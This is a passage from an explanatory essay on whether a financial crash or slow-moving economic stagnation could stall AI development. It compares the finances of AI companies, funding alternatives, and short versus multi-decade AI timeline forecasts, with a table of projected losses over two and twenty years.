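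On the other hand, Anthropic had $131 billion even before its share sale, enough to cover its computing costs at the third quarter's rate for more than three years without any revenue. It would probably protect its research for as long as it could, because its business plan, as Mowshowitz reads its filing, centers on making AI that improves AI. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic to argue that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first constraint on the leading developers. That argument is more convincing for Anthropic than for a company that loses as much money as OpenAI.

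Large technology companies could also keep developing AI with less money. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors "We can fund this plan", and Amazon, Google and Meta could all return to positive cash flow by building more slowly. If they lost interest, a government could fund the work instead. The $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026 is about 0.15% of American output. Governments have funded research on a large scale before when they thought it was urgent, as the United States did during the Second World War.

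Recent history also shows that AI can advance without a booming economy. OpenAI published its GPT-3 model in 2020, during the pandemic recession, and released ChatGPT in late 2022, when venture funding was falling. World output grew at an ordinary pace throughout this period. AI could still advance quickly because its share of the economy started out tiny and could multiply many times over. Once that share reaches a ceiling, economic growth will matter much more to AI's progress.

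Given these replies, a crash is unlikely to stop AI development for good. They are weaker reasons to expect only a short delay, because developers could lose their supply of chips, their customers and investors' confidence at the same time. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expected computing power to keep growing until 2030, but named a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons why it might not.

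### Decades against a few years

Most kinds of stagnation take effect slowly, while some forecasters expect very advanced AI very soon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. Its forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

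*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median estimate of about 20 years until all work that people can do remotely is automated. The table shows how much harm some slow-moving problems could do over each period.

| Trouble | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity grows by 1.21% a year instead of 2%, as in the worst stagnation trap | 1.5% | 14% |
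| Population shrinks by 1% a year | 2% | 18% |
| Research productivity falls by 5% a year | 10% | 64% |

Over two years, even the largest of these losses is very small compared with computing budgets that triple or quadruple every year. If the AI Futures Project is right, ageing, weak demand and harder discoveries will not have time to make much difference.

A financial crash is the only form of stagnation that could happen quickly enough to stall AI development, and it would have to come soon, because most of the chips that developers will use in 2027 are already running or on order. A crash late that year would limit how many copies of a new AI system companies could run more than it would limit their ability to build it.

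The short forecasts may well be wrong. Wiblin notes that the median forecast for general AI on the prediction site Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. The AI Futures Project then moved its forecast sharply earlier in 2026. Before that update, even the forecaster who expected automated AI researchers soonest gave only even odds that they would arrive before 2029. Forecasts that shift by a year or more within twelve months are too unstable to show that AI will arrive before a slump can affect it.

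Under Erdil's forecast, stagnation would have plenty of time to affect AI development. Spending that grew by 60% a year would reach even the 25% ceiling in 2034, about a decade before the date he thought most plausible. The remaining work could then go only as fast as the wider economy could pay for it.
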